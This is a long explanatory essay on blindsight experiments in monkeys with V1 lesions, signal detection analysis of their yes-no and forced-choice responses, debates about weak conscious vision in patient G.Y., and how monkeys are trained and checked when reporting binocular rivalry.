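In the 1997 study, Cowey and Stoerig also gave the monkeys a test in which at least one light appeared on every trial. The monkeys had to make one response to a single light and another to a pair, and the researchers varied the relative positions of the paired lights. When one light of a pair fell in the blind field, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if only the light in the sighted field had appeared.

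This result makes it less likely that the blank responses came from something peculiar to the square, because a monkey that left out the blind-field light still reported seeing the other one. But only two of the three monkeys consistently left it out, whereas all three gave blank responses when a blind-field light appeared alone. A light in the sighted field might also draw attention away from a weaker one on the other side, so this test alone cannot show that the monkeys had no experience of the blind-field light.

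Lights in the blind field could still affect how the monkeys responded to lights they saw. Cowey describes a later experiment in which he, Stoerig and a colleague flashed a light in the blind field a few tenths of a second before a target in the sighted field. The earlier light slowed the monkeys' responses to the target, as it did in patients. A monkey's brain can therefore register a blind-field light that the monkey does not report.

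### Four men take the monkeys' test

If the yes-no task detects blindsight, people with blindsight should respond as the monkeys did. Stoerig, Zontanou and Cowey compared four men with a monkey in *Aware or unaware* (2002). The men did the same task as the monkeys, and *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* cites a similar dissociation in their results. They could locate lights in the forced-choice task but failed to report them when "no light" was a possible answer.

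This matters because researchers can ask a man what he experienced. If patients who denied seeing the lights had nevertheless touched them in the yes-no task, a blank response would have been a poor test for blindsight in any species. The results from the men remove that objection, but they don't establish that the square meant the same to the monkeys, which learned only from rewards.

### Why the square is not a commentary key

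The yes-no task resembles the commentary keys that G.Y. used. Weiskrantz writes that the two methods share a rationale, in that the subject makes a choice about the stimulus and also gives an independent response that classifies it. This is true of the monkey experiments only if one takes the localization and yes-no tasks together.

| | Monkey, forced-choice task | Monkey, yes-no task | G.Y., commentary keys |
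|---|---|---|---|
| Blank trials | None | Some | None |
| Responses on each trial | One touch | One touch | Two key presses |
| What the subject reports | Where the light was | Where the light was, or that there was none | Which way the spot moved, then whether he was aware of it |
| What decides whether the answer is right | The light's position | Whether there was a light, and where | The direction of movement; nothing on the screen can settle the commentary |

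When G.Y. gave the right direction and then pressed "unaware", a single trial showed both accuracy and reported unawareness. The monkeys never produced such a trial. A monkey that touched a blind-field light had no way to report not having seen it, and a monkey that touched the square gave no sign of knowing where the light had been. Cowey and Stoerig used the monkey's performance in a different task months earlier to infer that it could have located the light.

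G.Y.'s commentary was about his own experience, so "unaware" could be a truthful answer when there was a spot on the screen, whereas the monkey's blank response was about the screen itself. If the monkey touched the square after a probe, it was wrong, because there had been a light. Treating this error as a report of not seeing assumes that the monkey made it because it had no visual experience of the light.

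Allen-Hermanson credits Stoerig with pointing out that it would be hard to train a monkey to use a real commentary key. To teach a monkey to touch a light and then indicate "no light", researchers would have to reward it for responding "no light" when there was a light. The monkey might then learn to treat this response as just the second step in earning its reward, and no longer use it to mean that nothing had appeared.

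Allen-Hermanson proposes getting around this by having the monkey give both answers with a single touch. Before surgery, the monkey would learn to touch a green square if a light appeared on either side and a red square if none did. It would then learn to touch a particular part of the green square depending on what the light was like. In his main version, the lights form an X or an O. He also suggests dividing the squares into quarters that stand for the light's position. This seems better suited to these monkeys, because they can locate lights in the blind field but, by his account, cannot recognise fruit or model snakes there.

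After removing V1 on one side, the researchers would flash a light in the blind field. If the monkey had missed it, it should touch the red square in a random quarter. If it had blindsight, it should touch the red square but tend to choose the quarter that matched the light's position, and so classify the light as absent and locate it with the same touch. That would be much closer to G.Y.'s trials. A random choice of quarter would be harder to interpret, because the monkey would have learned to choose between quarters only on the green square and might not do the same on the red one.

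### From "no light" to "unseen"

Cowey and Stoerig concluded in 1995 that their monkeys had "blindsight rather than degraded vision". In *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* they were more careful, writing that the results "suggest" that monkeys without V1 have blindsight rather than "phenomenal vision" (vision with conscious experience). They limited this claim to detecting brief, stationary targets, which is sensible because G.Y. was aware of fast-moving spots.

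They were bolder in a review in *Brain* the same year. Allen-Hermanson quotes the review as treating the blank responses as "evidence for phenomenal blindness". Cowey later wrote that the result "could hardly have been clearer". Weiskrantz writes in *Roots of blindsight* that monkeys, like people, classify blind-field stimuli as "unseen".

The monkeys touched the same square for a light in the blind field as for a blank trial, but this doesn't show that the light was unseen. Even "no light" is partly an interpretation, because a monkey that had learned to touch the square whenever it was unsure whether a light had appeared would have behaved the same way.

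## Does a blank response show an unseen light, or inattention, caution or weak vision?

A monkey might touch the "no light" square because it did not see the light, was attending to the other side of the screen, was unsure and chose cautiously, or had an experience too faint and strange to count as a light. Cowey and Stoerig's experiments cannot separate these explanations. A stricter experiment in 2015 makes caution an unlikely explanation for monkeys and inattention a less likely one. Weak conscious vision is harder to exclude, and researchers still argue about it in patients, even though patients can describe their experience.

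### Attention and memory

Kelly and Mole argue that the yes-no task may have changed what the monkeys noticed. Its rule was longer than the forced-choice task's, because a monkey also had to remember what to do when nothing flashed. In Allen-Hermanson's account of the argument, a task that takes up more working memory narrows attention, which makes it easier to miss something off to the side. The monkeys could then have consciously seen blind-field lights in the forced-choice task but overlooked them in the yes-no task.

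The evidence for both steps comes from studies of people. In one experiment that Kelly and Mole cite, pictures of faces distracted people more from reading names when they also had to remember a difficult series of numbers. Remembering the numbers presumably took up memory that people needed to stay focused on the names. The monkeys' longer rule would instead have to narrow their attention, because it was part of the task rather than an extra burden. But if the rule worked like the numbers, the monkeys should have become more distractible and noticed more in the blind field.

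The second step relies on studies of inattentional blindness, such as the experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. But even in these studies, people may report noticing nothing partly out of caution. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) found that people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still do better than chance when asked about the unexpected object's location or colour. It also included trials without an unexpected object, and found that people generally leaned towards saying they had noticed nothing.

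Allen-Hermanson agrees that Cowey and Stoerig should have obtained both responses to the same stimulus in the same setting, but he doubts that the monkeys had a problem with attention. Monkeys and people seem to control spatial attention largely from the parietal cortex, not from V1. Some people with parietal damage can attend to only one object at a time, and they recognise that object but cannot point to it. The monkeys, by contrast, could point to lights but could not recognise fruit or model snakes, though snakes should be especially likely to attract a monkey's attention. They failed even when they seemed to be attending to the blind field.

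This counts against a lasting disorder of attention, but Kelly and Mole's argument doesn't require one. A monkey with healthy attention could overlook a weak signal while concentrating on the side where it sees well. The failure with snakes suggests that the monkeys' vision itself was poor, but weak conscious vision would explain that just as well as blindsight.

Allen-Hermanson's proposed test with the divided red and green squares would deal with inattention better, because a monkey that had simply overlooked the stimulus could not reliably choose the matching part of the red "no light" square. He writes that a matching choice on the red square would be "proof of blindsight", but this goes too far, since a monkey that saw the stimulus too dimly to risk answering "light" might respond in the same way. He also suggests that researchers might avoid surgery by using magnetic pulses over V1,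 which can briefly produce similar effects in people.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a subject's ability to detect a stimulus from its readiness to report one. It assumes that every trial, even a blank one, gives the subject some sensory evidence. The amount varies randomly, but is higher on average when there is a stimulus. The subject reports a stimulus when the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the difference between the average evidence with and without a stimulus, measured in standard deviations.

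In a yes-no task, researchers calculate both quantities from the hit rate *H*, which is the proportion of stimuli that get a yes, and the false alarm rate *F*, which is the proportion of blanks that get a yes:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The subject leans neither way if *c* is zero and towards answering "no" if it is positive.

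In a two-way forced-choice task, the subject compares the evidence from two places, or two moments, and chooses the one with more. The subject never has to decide whether there was enough evidence to say that something was there. If the subject has no preference for either option, sensitivity depends only on the proportion of correct answers, *P*:

*d′* = √2 × *z*(*P*)

The √2 appears because the difference between two equally noisy amounts varies √2 times as much as either amount alone. For subjects that prefer one place, *H* is how often they choose the first place when the stimulus is there, and *F* is how often they choose the first place when the stimulus is in the second. Sensitivity is [*z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)] / √2, and the formula for *c* gives the strength of the preference.

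Suppose a subject has a *d′* of 1 and a strict criterion, 1.5 standard deviations above the average evidence on a blank trial. The evidence reaches that level on 7 percent of blank trials and 31 percent of stimulus trials. Since *z*(31%) is about −0.5 and *z*(7%) is about −1.5, the formulas give a *d′* of 1 and a *c* of 1. The subject therefore misses more than two thirds of the stimuli. With the same evidence, the subject is right 76 percent of the time in two-way forced choice.

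The subject may have had a weak experience on every trial and said yes only when the experience was strong, so these two scores do not show that the subject located stimuli without seeing them. Phillips and Block call this the "problem of the criterion". Psychologists raised it against many early claims of unconscious perception in healthy people, long before anyone applied it to monkeys.

Caution may explain some of Cowey and Stoerig's results. Their monkeys also responded to lights in the sighted field during the same task, and those lights would have produced much stronger signals. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, cite evidence that healthy people don't easily use different criteria for different places. A monkey that used one criterion for the whole screen, set to suit the strong signals, would have rejected many of the weak ones. D.B. may have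 done something similar when he stopped reporting awareness after experimenters mixed blind-field trials with sighted-field ones.

### The same targets in the same session

Masatoshi Yoshida and Tadashi Isa designed the experiment in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015) to answer these objections. They trained two monkeys, T and A, on a forced-choice task and a yes-no task before removing V1 on the left side, and ran the main tests 16 to 24 months after surgery. A small spot appeared in one of two places, both on the same side of the screen, just as the fixation point disappeared. In the forced-choice task, the monkey earned juice by looking at the spot. In the yes-no task, the spot appeared on only 30 percent of trials at first. On the other trials, the monkey earned juice by keeping its eyes still for 700 milliseconds, which served as its blank response.

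The monkeys did both tasks in the same session, with identical targets. The new experiment also left out the outlined square, which might have affected the earlier results. When lesioned monkeys watched film clips in another of Yoshida's experiments, they almost always looked first at something conspicuous on their sighted side. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys may therefore have touched the square partly because it stood out. In the new experiment, blind-field and sighted-field targets appeared in separate blocks, so a monkey working with blind-field targets had no reason to watch the other side.

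To compare the tasks, Yoshida and Isa first assumed that a monkey either knew where the target was or guessed. If it knew on a proportion *k* of forced-choice trials and guessed correctly on half the rest, its proportion correct would be *P* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*P* − 1. Monkey T was right on 93.8 percent of forced-choice trials in its blind field, so on this assumption it would have known where the target was on 87.6 percent. But when "no target" was a possible answer, it looked at the target only 50.6 percent of the time.

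Performance with healthy vision might also fall short of this prediction when a target is hard to see. The researchers therefore repeated both tasks in the sighted field with a very faint target, at a contrast of 0.05 compared with 0.7 for the targets in the blind field.

| Condition and monkey | Correct in forced choice | Targets found in yes-no, predicted | Targets found in yes-no, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
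| Blind field, monkey T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Blind field, monkey A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Sighted field, faint target, monkey T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Sighted field, faint target, monkey A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Both monkeys did slightly better than predicted with the faint target. Monkey A provides the better comparison because its forced-choice scores were almost equal for the faint target and the one in its blind field, whereas Monkey T found the faint target harder to locate.

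The monkeys had to remember the same rule in both conditions, so the memory load of the yes-no task alone cannot explain the shortfall. Kelly and Mole could reply that memory load impairs performance more in a damaged part of the visual field. They had already raised the possibility that a monkey with brain damage might miss even a task-relevant stimulus if its attention was elsewhere. In this experiment, though, nothing obvious would have drawn the monkeys' attention elsewhere.

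Few of the misses can have happened because the monkeys ran out of time to decide. They had 700 milliseconds to respond, and only 1.3 percent of their eye movements started after 350 milliseconds.

### Varying the number of targets

Caution could still make a monkey respond less often than the predicted 2*P* − 1. The prediction assumes that the monkey either knows about a target or has no information about it, and that it always looks when it knows. In signal detection theory, evidence comes in degrees, and a subject can have some without acting on it. The subject in the worked example scored 76 percent in forced choice, which predicts 52 percent yes responses, but it said yes to only 31 percent of the stimuli because its criterion was strict.

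Caution could in principle also explain Monkey T's scores. A forced-choice score of 93.8 percent corresponds to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.2. A subject with that sensitivity would report only half the targets in a yes-no task if its criterion was strict enough to limit false alarms to about 1.5 percent.

To distinguish caution from weak vision, Yoshida and Isa varied the proportion of trials with a target, in blocks of more than a hundred trials. The monkeys looked more readily when targets were common and stayed still more often when they were rare. Each proportion gave one hit rate and one false alarm rate, and they plotted these pairs to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A subject that becomes more cautious moves to a point on the same curve with fewer hits and fewer false alarms, whereas a less sensitive subject has a lower curve, with fewer hits at any given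 false alarm rate.

The blind-field curves were lopsided, which suggests that the evidence varied by different amounts on target and blank trials. Ordinary *d′* assumes equal variation, so the researchers used a related measure, *d*ₐ, which divides the distance between the two averages by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. They also divided forced-choice sensitivity by √2 to put the two tasks on the same scale.

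The blind-field analysis covered 6,043 trials from monkey T and 4,452 from monkey A. Both monkeys' sensitivity was clearly lower in the yes-no task than in forced choice. When the faint target was in the sighted field, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the tasks. This is much stronger evidence than the shortfall from 2*P* − 1, because a stricter criterion alone cannot lower a monkey's whole curve.

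The remaining difference in the blind field seems to come from the loss of V1, not from the target having two possible locations. Two locations might make the yes-no task harder for any subject, because random activity at either one could be mistaken for a target. But the faint target could also appear in two places, and the sensitivities for it matched.

### More willing to look

Both of Yoshida and Isa's monkeys detected targets in the blind field better than chance in the yes-no task, whereas Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys hardly ever touched the lights there. Yoshida and Isa's may have detected more because they didn't have to deal with strong signals from the sighted field at the same time. They also responded differently, moving their eyes to report a target and holding them still to report a blank.

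In the blind field, these monkeys tended to answer yes. When half the trials had a target, monkey T looked significantly more readily than an ideal observer would have. Monkey A leaned the same way by a similar amount, but not quite significantly (p = 0.065). With the faint target in the sighted field, neither monkey leaned significantly either way. The blind-field misses therefore cannot be due to a general caution about answering yes.

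G.Y. had the opposite bias. Phillips reports that when Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested him in a yes-no task, his *c* was about 2, which is extremely cautious. His bias almost disappeared when they had him say yes if he saw a stimulus and otherwise guess whether there had been one. Yoshida and Isa think this version is closer to what their monkeys did, because a monkey can guess for juice without reporting that it saw anything.

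They also suggest that the monkeys' bias could come from the difference between moving the eyes and keeping them still, since a monkey may be inclined to move its eyes once the fixation point disappears. But the fixation point also disappeared in the sighted-field tests, so this can't easily explain why the monkeys leaned towards yes only in the blind field.

Psychologists usually take better-than-chance detection as a sign of some awareness. Yoshida and Isa suggest that the monkeys might instead have guessed well without any awareness, or had the feeling that something happened, as in type II blindsight. Yoshida and Isa favour the first explanation, partly because the monkeys' targets were stationary. G.Y.'s sensitivity differs between the two tasks only for stationary stimuli, and he often reports some awareness of moving ones.

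That is a lot to infer from one man, especially since he also sometimes reports awareness of stationary stimuli. The comparison could be tested with moving targets. If the monkeys are like G.Y., the difference between the tasks should then disappear.

### Is blindsight weak conscious vision?

If patients have weak conscious vision in their blind fields, the comparison with G.Y. suggests that the monkeys may have it too. In 1983, Campion, Latto and Smith argued in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* that researchers had not yet shown anything more unusual than weak conscious vision in patients. As Phillips quotes them, blindsight was "no more than the effect of using different decision criteria with degraded vision". They thought the evidence was too weak to justify positing a second, unconscious kind of vision, but they did not claim to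 have proved that patients were conscious of the stimuli.

Some critics thought researchers had underestimated vision without V1. Legg, in *Is subcortical vision necessarily mediated by the superior colliculus?*, pointed out that researchers usually tested patients with small, brief flashes. Work on rats suggested that some visual centres below the cortex respond better to large stimuli that change slowly. Poor performance with a small spot may therefore be a poor guide to how well a patient or monkey could detect other stimuli.

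Azzopardi and Cowey made the main attempt to test the caution explanation in a patient, G.Y., in work published in 1997 and 1998. With stationary stimuli in his blind field, he was more sensitive in two-way forced choice than in the yes-no task, even after the √2 correction. People with healthy vision showed no such difference. *The nature of blindsight* presents this result as support for unconscious vision, because some information seems to be available for choosing between options but not for detecting a stimulus. With moving stimuli, the difference in sensitivity disappeared, and his criterion was enough to explain why he seemed to do worse in the yes-no task.

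Phillips argues that the result with stationary stimuli could also come from one weak conscious signal, if G.Y.'s criterion was unstable. If the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of *s*, in the same units as the evidence, the measured sensitivity in the yes-no task falls from *d′* to *d′*/√(1 + *s*²). For example, when *s* is 1, a true *d′* of 1 is measured as about 0.71. Forced choice isn't affected, because it doesn't use this criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested the same explanation in 2001, after finding that G.Y.'s answers depended on earlier trials in a way consistent with an unstable criterion.

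Phillips also doubts that the √2 rule is reliable, because it has failed in some experiments with healthy people. Michel and Lau reply that some of those failures may come from assuming that the evidence varies equally on stimulus and blank trials. When Azzopardi and Cowey plotted full ROC curves, the rule held in G.Y.'s sighted field. Its failure for stationary stimuli in his blind field is too specific to be explained by the rule being generally unreliable.

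Both sides accept that G.Y.'s criterion may have been unstable, but disagree about why. Phillips thinks that patients have too little experience with such stimuli to settle on a consistent standard. Michel and Lau think that people normally steady their criterion by saying yes when they see something, and that G.Y. could not do this because he saw nothing. Their explanation fits his better performance with motion, which he was sometimes aware of. But Michel and Lau acknowledge that he may also have used motion in his blind field more often in everyday life, which would support Phillips's explanation, though they know of no evidence that he did.

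### Bets and reports

Michel and Lau think an experiment that matched performance is better evidence of a loss of awareness. In 2011, Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in G.Y.'s sighted field until he judged them no more accurately than those in his blind field. He still reported awareness on 43 percent of sighted-field trials, but on only 3 percent of blind-field trials.

Phillips answers that people can perform equally well while having different experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the lamp's position, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. G.Y. may likewise have had odd experiences in his blind field that helped him choose correctly but that he was reluctant to call awareness.

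G.Y. also bet on his answers in this experiment. According to Michel and Lau, he placed high bets as often in the blind field as in the sighted field, but in the blind field his bets predicted less reliably whether he was right. This makes general caution unlikely, because a cautious man should have bet less. The betting is weaker evidence that he had no experience at all. He may have known from years of testing that he usually did well in his blind field, and bet accordingly, whether or not he dimly saw the stimulus on a given trial.

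Some of G.Y.'s other reports are hard to reconcile with complete unawareness. Phillips describes a 1997 experiment in which G.Y. had to say in which of two intervals a black disc had flashed. When the researchers told him where to expect it, he was right on 98 percent of trials at one position and 97 percent at another. He reported awareness on 65 percent of trials at the first position and 62 percent at the second, and said that he was "seeing a lot". Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli. They argue that what matters is whether patients ever do well without relevant awareness, and that a person cannot tell which of two shapes appeared from a vague sense of something happening.

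*Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* had a patient, S.L., rate her awareness on a scale with several levels instead of answering yes or no. On trials with no stimulus, she chose "no experience" between 70 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the task. Phillips cites the study as evidence that patients will report awareness if given a suitable scale. Michel and Lau object that she performed at chance in four of five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time. But the study also found that she performed above chance when the stimuli were easy to tell apart, so the disagreement may depend partly on which results one counts.

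In a task that Phillips discusses, G.Y. had to name the place where a striped patch had not appeared. With high-contrast patches in his blind field, he wrongly named the patch's actual place 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when he was asked to name that place (64 percent). Persaud and Cowey took this as a sign that his information about the patch's location was unconscious, because otherwise he would have used it to avoid naming that place.

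Phillips suggests that G.Y. may have guessed in his usual way unless he was confident he had seen the patch. With a strict enough criterion, he would make the same errors even if he had weak conscious vision. This is possible, but then a very cautious patient could fail almost any test that required him to act on what he saw.

### Two kinds of criterion

Michel and Lau think a cautious criterion can itself reflect a lack of awareness. They distinguish the response criterion, which determines when a person says yes, from a perceptual criterion, which determines when brain activity produces an experience. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, usually without making the person see a faint elephant. If a stimulus produces too little activity to reach the perceptual criterion, the person may not experience it, though the activity could still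 improve accuracy on a forced choice.

They support this with experiments in which changes to sensory areas altered how readily animals responded. In one, researchers manipulated V1 neurons in mice, which made the mice more or less willing to respond but had little effect on their sensitivity. The manipulation changed unpredictably from one stimulus to the next, probably too fast for the mice to adjust a deliberate strategy. In another experiment, manipulating the superior colliculus similarly made monkeys more willing to answer yes. These results show that sensory activity can shift a measured criterion, but not that an experience appeared or disappeared when the criterion shifted.

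Phillips thinks a second criterion is unnecessary because one weak conscious signal and a strict response criterion can explain the same answers. His account is simpler, but signal detection theory cannot distinguish the two, because either criterion could produce the same hits and false alarms. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* describes the general sceptical argument that people who are unsure whether they saw a weak stimulus tend to say they did not. *Who's afraid of response bias?* warns against the opposite mistake of focusing so much on removing criterion effects that researchers are misled about awareness.

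The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has since questioned the practice of matching performance or signal strength. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), he compares it to studying the effects of height while keeping bone length constant. Being taller is mostly a matter of having longer bones, so this would remove most of the difference under study. If a strong signal is part of what makes an experience conscious, matching signal strength could likewise remove much of the difference between conscious and unconscious perception.

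Michel and Lau answer that blindsight shows that consciousness and signal strength can vary independently, but Schwitzgebel finds this too quick. A person's height can change slightly during the day without any change in bone length, but treating bone length as a separate variable to control for would still be a mistake. Blindsight could therefore be genuine and still be a poor guide to how consciousness and signal strength are usually related.

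### What this would mean for the monkeys

Phillips limits his argument to people, but if he is right, Yoshida and Isa's comparison of the monkeys with G.Y. no longer supports their conclusion. They say that G.Y.'s visual experience "was completely abolished" and take the monkeys' similar results as evidence of blindsight. If G.Y. has weak conscious vision, the similarity suggests that the monkeys have it too. If the four men who did Cowey and Stoerig's tasks also had weak conscious vision, their failure to report the lights would show that cautious patients can fail the test, not that the test detects unconscious vision.

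But Phillips's explanation doesn't fit the monkeys well. He attributes patients' denials to a strict criterion, whereas Yoshida and Isa's monkeys were biased towards answering yes. A weak-vision account of their results would therefore have to depend mainly on an unstable criterion. That criterion would also have to be unstable only in the blind field, because the monkeys' sensitivity was similar in both tasks when they looked for faint targets in the sighted field.

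Yoshida and Isa left out the first 20 trials after each change in target frequency, while the monkeys were still adjusting, but they did not measure how much the criterion varied after that. Researchers could look for such variation in the order of the monkeys' responses, as Azzopardi and Cowey did with G.Y. If each response depended more strongly on the previous ones in the blind field than in the sighted field, an unstable criterion would be a more convincing explanation.

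Even then, the cause could be in the signal. If the evidence at both target positions rose and fell together from trial to trial, a monkey could still tell which position had more evidence, but would find it harder to judge whether either had enough to indicate a target. In signal detection theory, this has the same effect as a criterion that shifts between trials. Yoshida and Isa's experiment is therefore good evidence that losing V1 harms detection more than localization, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys had any experience of the targets they missed.

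## How is a monkey trained to report rivalry, and how are its reports checked?

Researchers use displays in which the image physically changes to teach a monkey to press one lever for one image and a second lever for another. They then add periods of rivalry without signaling them to the monkey. They check its reports by testing it on displays with a known answer and by comparing the timing of its lever presses with people's. Trained monkeys do well on these checks, so they are very unlikely to be pressing at random. But a monkey could also pass by responding to whichever image was dominant in its visual system, whether or not it experienced that image.

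### Nothing to reward

In the blindsight experiments, researchers knew whether and where a light had appeared, so they could reward correct answers. In rivalry, they can't tell from the screen which answer is correct. If they rewarded every press, the monkey would learn that any press earns a reward. If they rewarded regular alternation, the monkey would learn to alternate regularly whatever it saw.

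In his doctoral thesis, *Brain Mechanisms of Visual Awareness*, Leopold (1997) calls rivalry "an inherently 'private' event for monkeys as well as humans". Experimenters can at least tell people what to report. Leon and Shadlen (1998), writing from outside the field in *Exploring the Neurophysiology of Decisions*, similarly say that there is no way to know whether the monkey is reporting faithfully, but they accept that the control experiments make this likely.

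Blake (1989) credits Myerson, Miezin and Allman with some progress, in 1981, towards behavioural tests of rivalry in nonhuman mammals. In 1989 Logothetis and Schall trained monkeys to report the direction of moving stripes by looking to one side at the end of each trial. During rivalry, the stripes shown to the two eyes moved in opposite directions. The eyes follow moving stripes involuntarily, and during training the researchers used these movements as evidence, independent of the monkey's report, of which direction it saw. Stationary images do not provide this evidence.

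### From coloured lights to rivalry

*Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (Leopold and Logothetis, 1996) describes two rhesus monkeys that reported rivalry between two stationary gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), one tilted to the left and the other to the right. Leopold's thesis covers the training of three monkeys in more detail.

The monkeys first learned to sit in a chair and pull two levers on its front for juice. Within a week or two, they could pull the left lever when a light turned green and the right when it turned red. They then learned to use the left lever for a left-tilted grating and the right for a right-tilted one. The tilt was always easy to see, because the researchers never used stripes within five degrees of vertical or horizontal.

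Next, the researchers gradually gave juice less often. At first the monkeys got juice after every correct response, then after only some correct responses, and finally in one large serving after a long series of them. This prepared the monkeys for rivalry, when the researchers could not reward individual presses. The monkeys still learned about their mistakes, because a wrong press ended the series immediately and they got no juice.

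The researchers then imitated rivalry with displays that had a known answer. One grating faded out while the other faded in, and the monkeys had to wait until the new one was about 75 percent visible before responding. Some displays mixed both orientations, and for these the monkeys had to press neither lever. Logothetis and Leopold (1995), in *On the Physiology of Bistable Percepts*, explain that the gradual fades taught the monkeys to wait for a clear image instead of pressing hastily at the start of rivalry, when people often see a mixture.

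In the final task, a monkey kept its eyes on a small spot for up to 25 seconds. Periods of real change alternated unpredictably with 4 to 12 seconds of rivalry. The monkey wore glasses that let each eye see only every other frame on the screen, so the researchers could start or end rivalry by changing the frames.

During rivalry, the monkey had no immediate incentive to report truthfully, because it could press either lever without penalty and still earn its juice by responding correctly when the images physically changed. The training therefore works best if the monkey cannot tell physical changes from rivalry, or if it keeps applying the rule out of habit. Yilmaz and colleagues note in their work with people that physical changes made to imitate rivalry are clearer and have more definite timing than the transitions in actual rivalry, so monkeys may sometimes be able to tell the two apart.

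### Catch trials

Leopold and Logothetis checked for careless pressing with catch trials, which turned rivalry into an unambiguous display shortly after the monkey pressed a lever. In some trials, the grating the monkey had just reported gradually replaced the other one, and the monkey was supposed to do nothing. In others, the unreported grating replaced the reported one, and the monkey had to press the other lever promptly. Leopold also used mixtures, for which the monkey had to let go of both levers.

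The monkeys were right more than 95 percent of the time, both on catch trials and during the ordinary periods of physical alternation. A monkey that stopped watching during rivalry, or just switched levers every few seconds, would soon make mistakes on catch trials. When a monkey's performance slipped, the researchers went back to unambiguous displays for what Leopold calls "remedial training".

However, a catch trial doesn't show whether the preceding report was true. Suppose the monkey sees the right-tilted grating but presses the left lever. If the display then becomes entirely left-tilted, the monkey is correct if it does nothing. If the display becomes entirely right-tilted, the monkey can see the change and press the right lever. It can pass either way despite its false report. The 95 percent therefore measures how well the monkeys followed the rule when the answer was clear, and the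 accuracy of their reports during rivalry remains unknown.

This uncertainty can affect what researchers conclude about the brain. Leopold describes a very similar experiment in John Allman's laboratory, which found little or no change in neurons' average firing when the monkeys reported a different image. He thinks those monkeys were probably reporting unreliably. He may be right, but researchers need to validate the reports from behaviour alone. If they trusted reports only when neurons' firing changed with them, they could not use the reports to find out which neurons follow perception.

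### How long each image lasts

Leopold and Logothetis also compared how long each image stayed dominant for monkeys and for people. These periods, called phases, are irregular. Most are fairly close to the average, very short ones are rare, and a few are much longer. Researchers usually describe this pattern with a gamma distribution, in which the relative frequency of a phase of length *t* is

*f*(*t*) = λʳ tʳ⁻¹ e^(−λt) / Γ(r)

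Here r determines the shape and λ the time scale, while Γ(r) is a constant for any given r. The mean is r/λ and the standard deviation is √r/λ. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation leaves √r, so

r = (mean / standard deviation)²

The value of r would be 1 if a monkey were equally likely to switch levers at every moment, however long it had been since the last switch, and very large if it switched at almost regular intervals.

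The table shows the results of this formula for the monkey and human data from 1996, and for one person from the 1995 memo by Logothetis and Leopold.

| Data | Phases | Mean | Standard deviation | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey, 1996 | 2,762 | 2,340 ms | 1,148 ms | 4.2 |
| Human, 1996 | 3,251 | 1,436 ms | 691 ms | 4.3 |
| One person, 1995 | 954 | 3,368 ms | 2,072 ms | 2.6 |

The monkey's phases lasted about 60 percent longer on average than those in the 1996 human data, but varied by almost the same amount relative to their mean. The longer average is not a concern, because average phase length depends on the images and the individual. The person in the 1995 memo had longer phases than the monkey.

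The close match between 4.2 and 4.3 is partly luck, because by the same calculation the two sets of human data differ from each other far more than the monkey data differ from the first. The value of r also depends on the method. Logothetis and Leopold divided each of the same monkey phases by the average for its session, fitted a gamma curve, and got an r of 7.2. Dividing by the session average removes differences between sessions, which otherwise increase the standard deviation and lower r. Fitting a curve may also give less weight to the few very long phases. Their fitted values for four people ranged from 3.5 to 9.1, so the monkey's value is within the human range, though that range is wide.

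To test whether random pressing could also produce a gamma distribution of intervals between presses, Logothetis and Leopold asked people to ignore the display and press the levers at random. Their intervals differed significantly from a gamma distribution. This makes it less likely that the monkeys were pressing at random, although a monkey that switches levers out of habit might not behave like a person trying to be random.

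The monkeys probably did not copy the timing of the training displays either. According to Leopold's thesis, the unambiguous gratings lasted from one to five seconds, with every length equally likely. A monkey that had learned this timing should have switched its report about every three seconds on average, without the occasional much longer periods typical of rivalry.

The gamma distribution cannot by itself establish what a monkey is reporting, because other changes in perception have similar distributions. Although Leopold calls it a "signature" of rivalry, he found much the same pattern when a person reported reversals of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip in depth. Yilmaz and colleagues found that the transitions between images in rivalry also have gamma-like durations.

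### Changing one eye's image

A stronger check uses an effect that the psychologist Willem Levelt described in 1965. When the contrast of one image increases, the other image's periods of dominance become shorter. The stronger image's own periods hardly change, though one might expect them to lengthen. For example, if each image usually dominates for two seconds at a time, strengthening the left one might leave its periods at two seconds and shorten the right one's to one second. The viewer then sees the left image for a larger share of the time and switches between the two more often.

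Leopold and Logothetis kept one grating at full contrast and varied the other's contrast. When they reduced it, the full-contrast grating's periods of dominance became much longer, while the other's changed little. People showed the same pattern. The thesis reports it in two monkeys and a person.

The monkeys had no obvious reason to produce this pattern deliberately, since their juice did not depend on it. A monkey that simply preferred the stronger image would probably have kept reporting that image for longer at a time. Pressing at random or in a fixed rhythm would not produce the pattern either, because the intervals would not depend on the contrast. Logothetis and Leopold consider the pattern better evidence than the gamma distribution, and it is much harder to explain if the presses did not follow the alternations of rivalry.

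### Blends and flash suppression

When researchers use gratings, they can keep the images small to reduce the time a viewer spends seeing patches of both images. Photographs of faces and animals can't always be so small, so monkeys need a way to report a mixture. In *The role of temporal cortical areas in perceptual organization*, Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997) explicitly trained their monkeys to do this.

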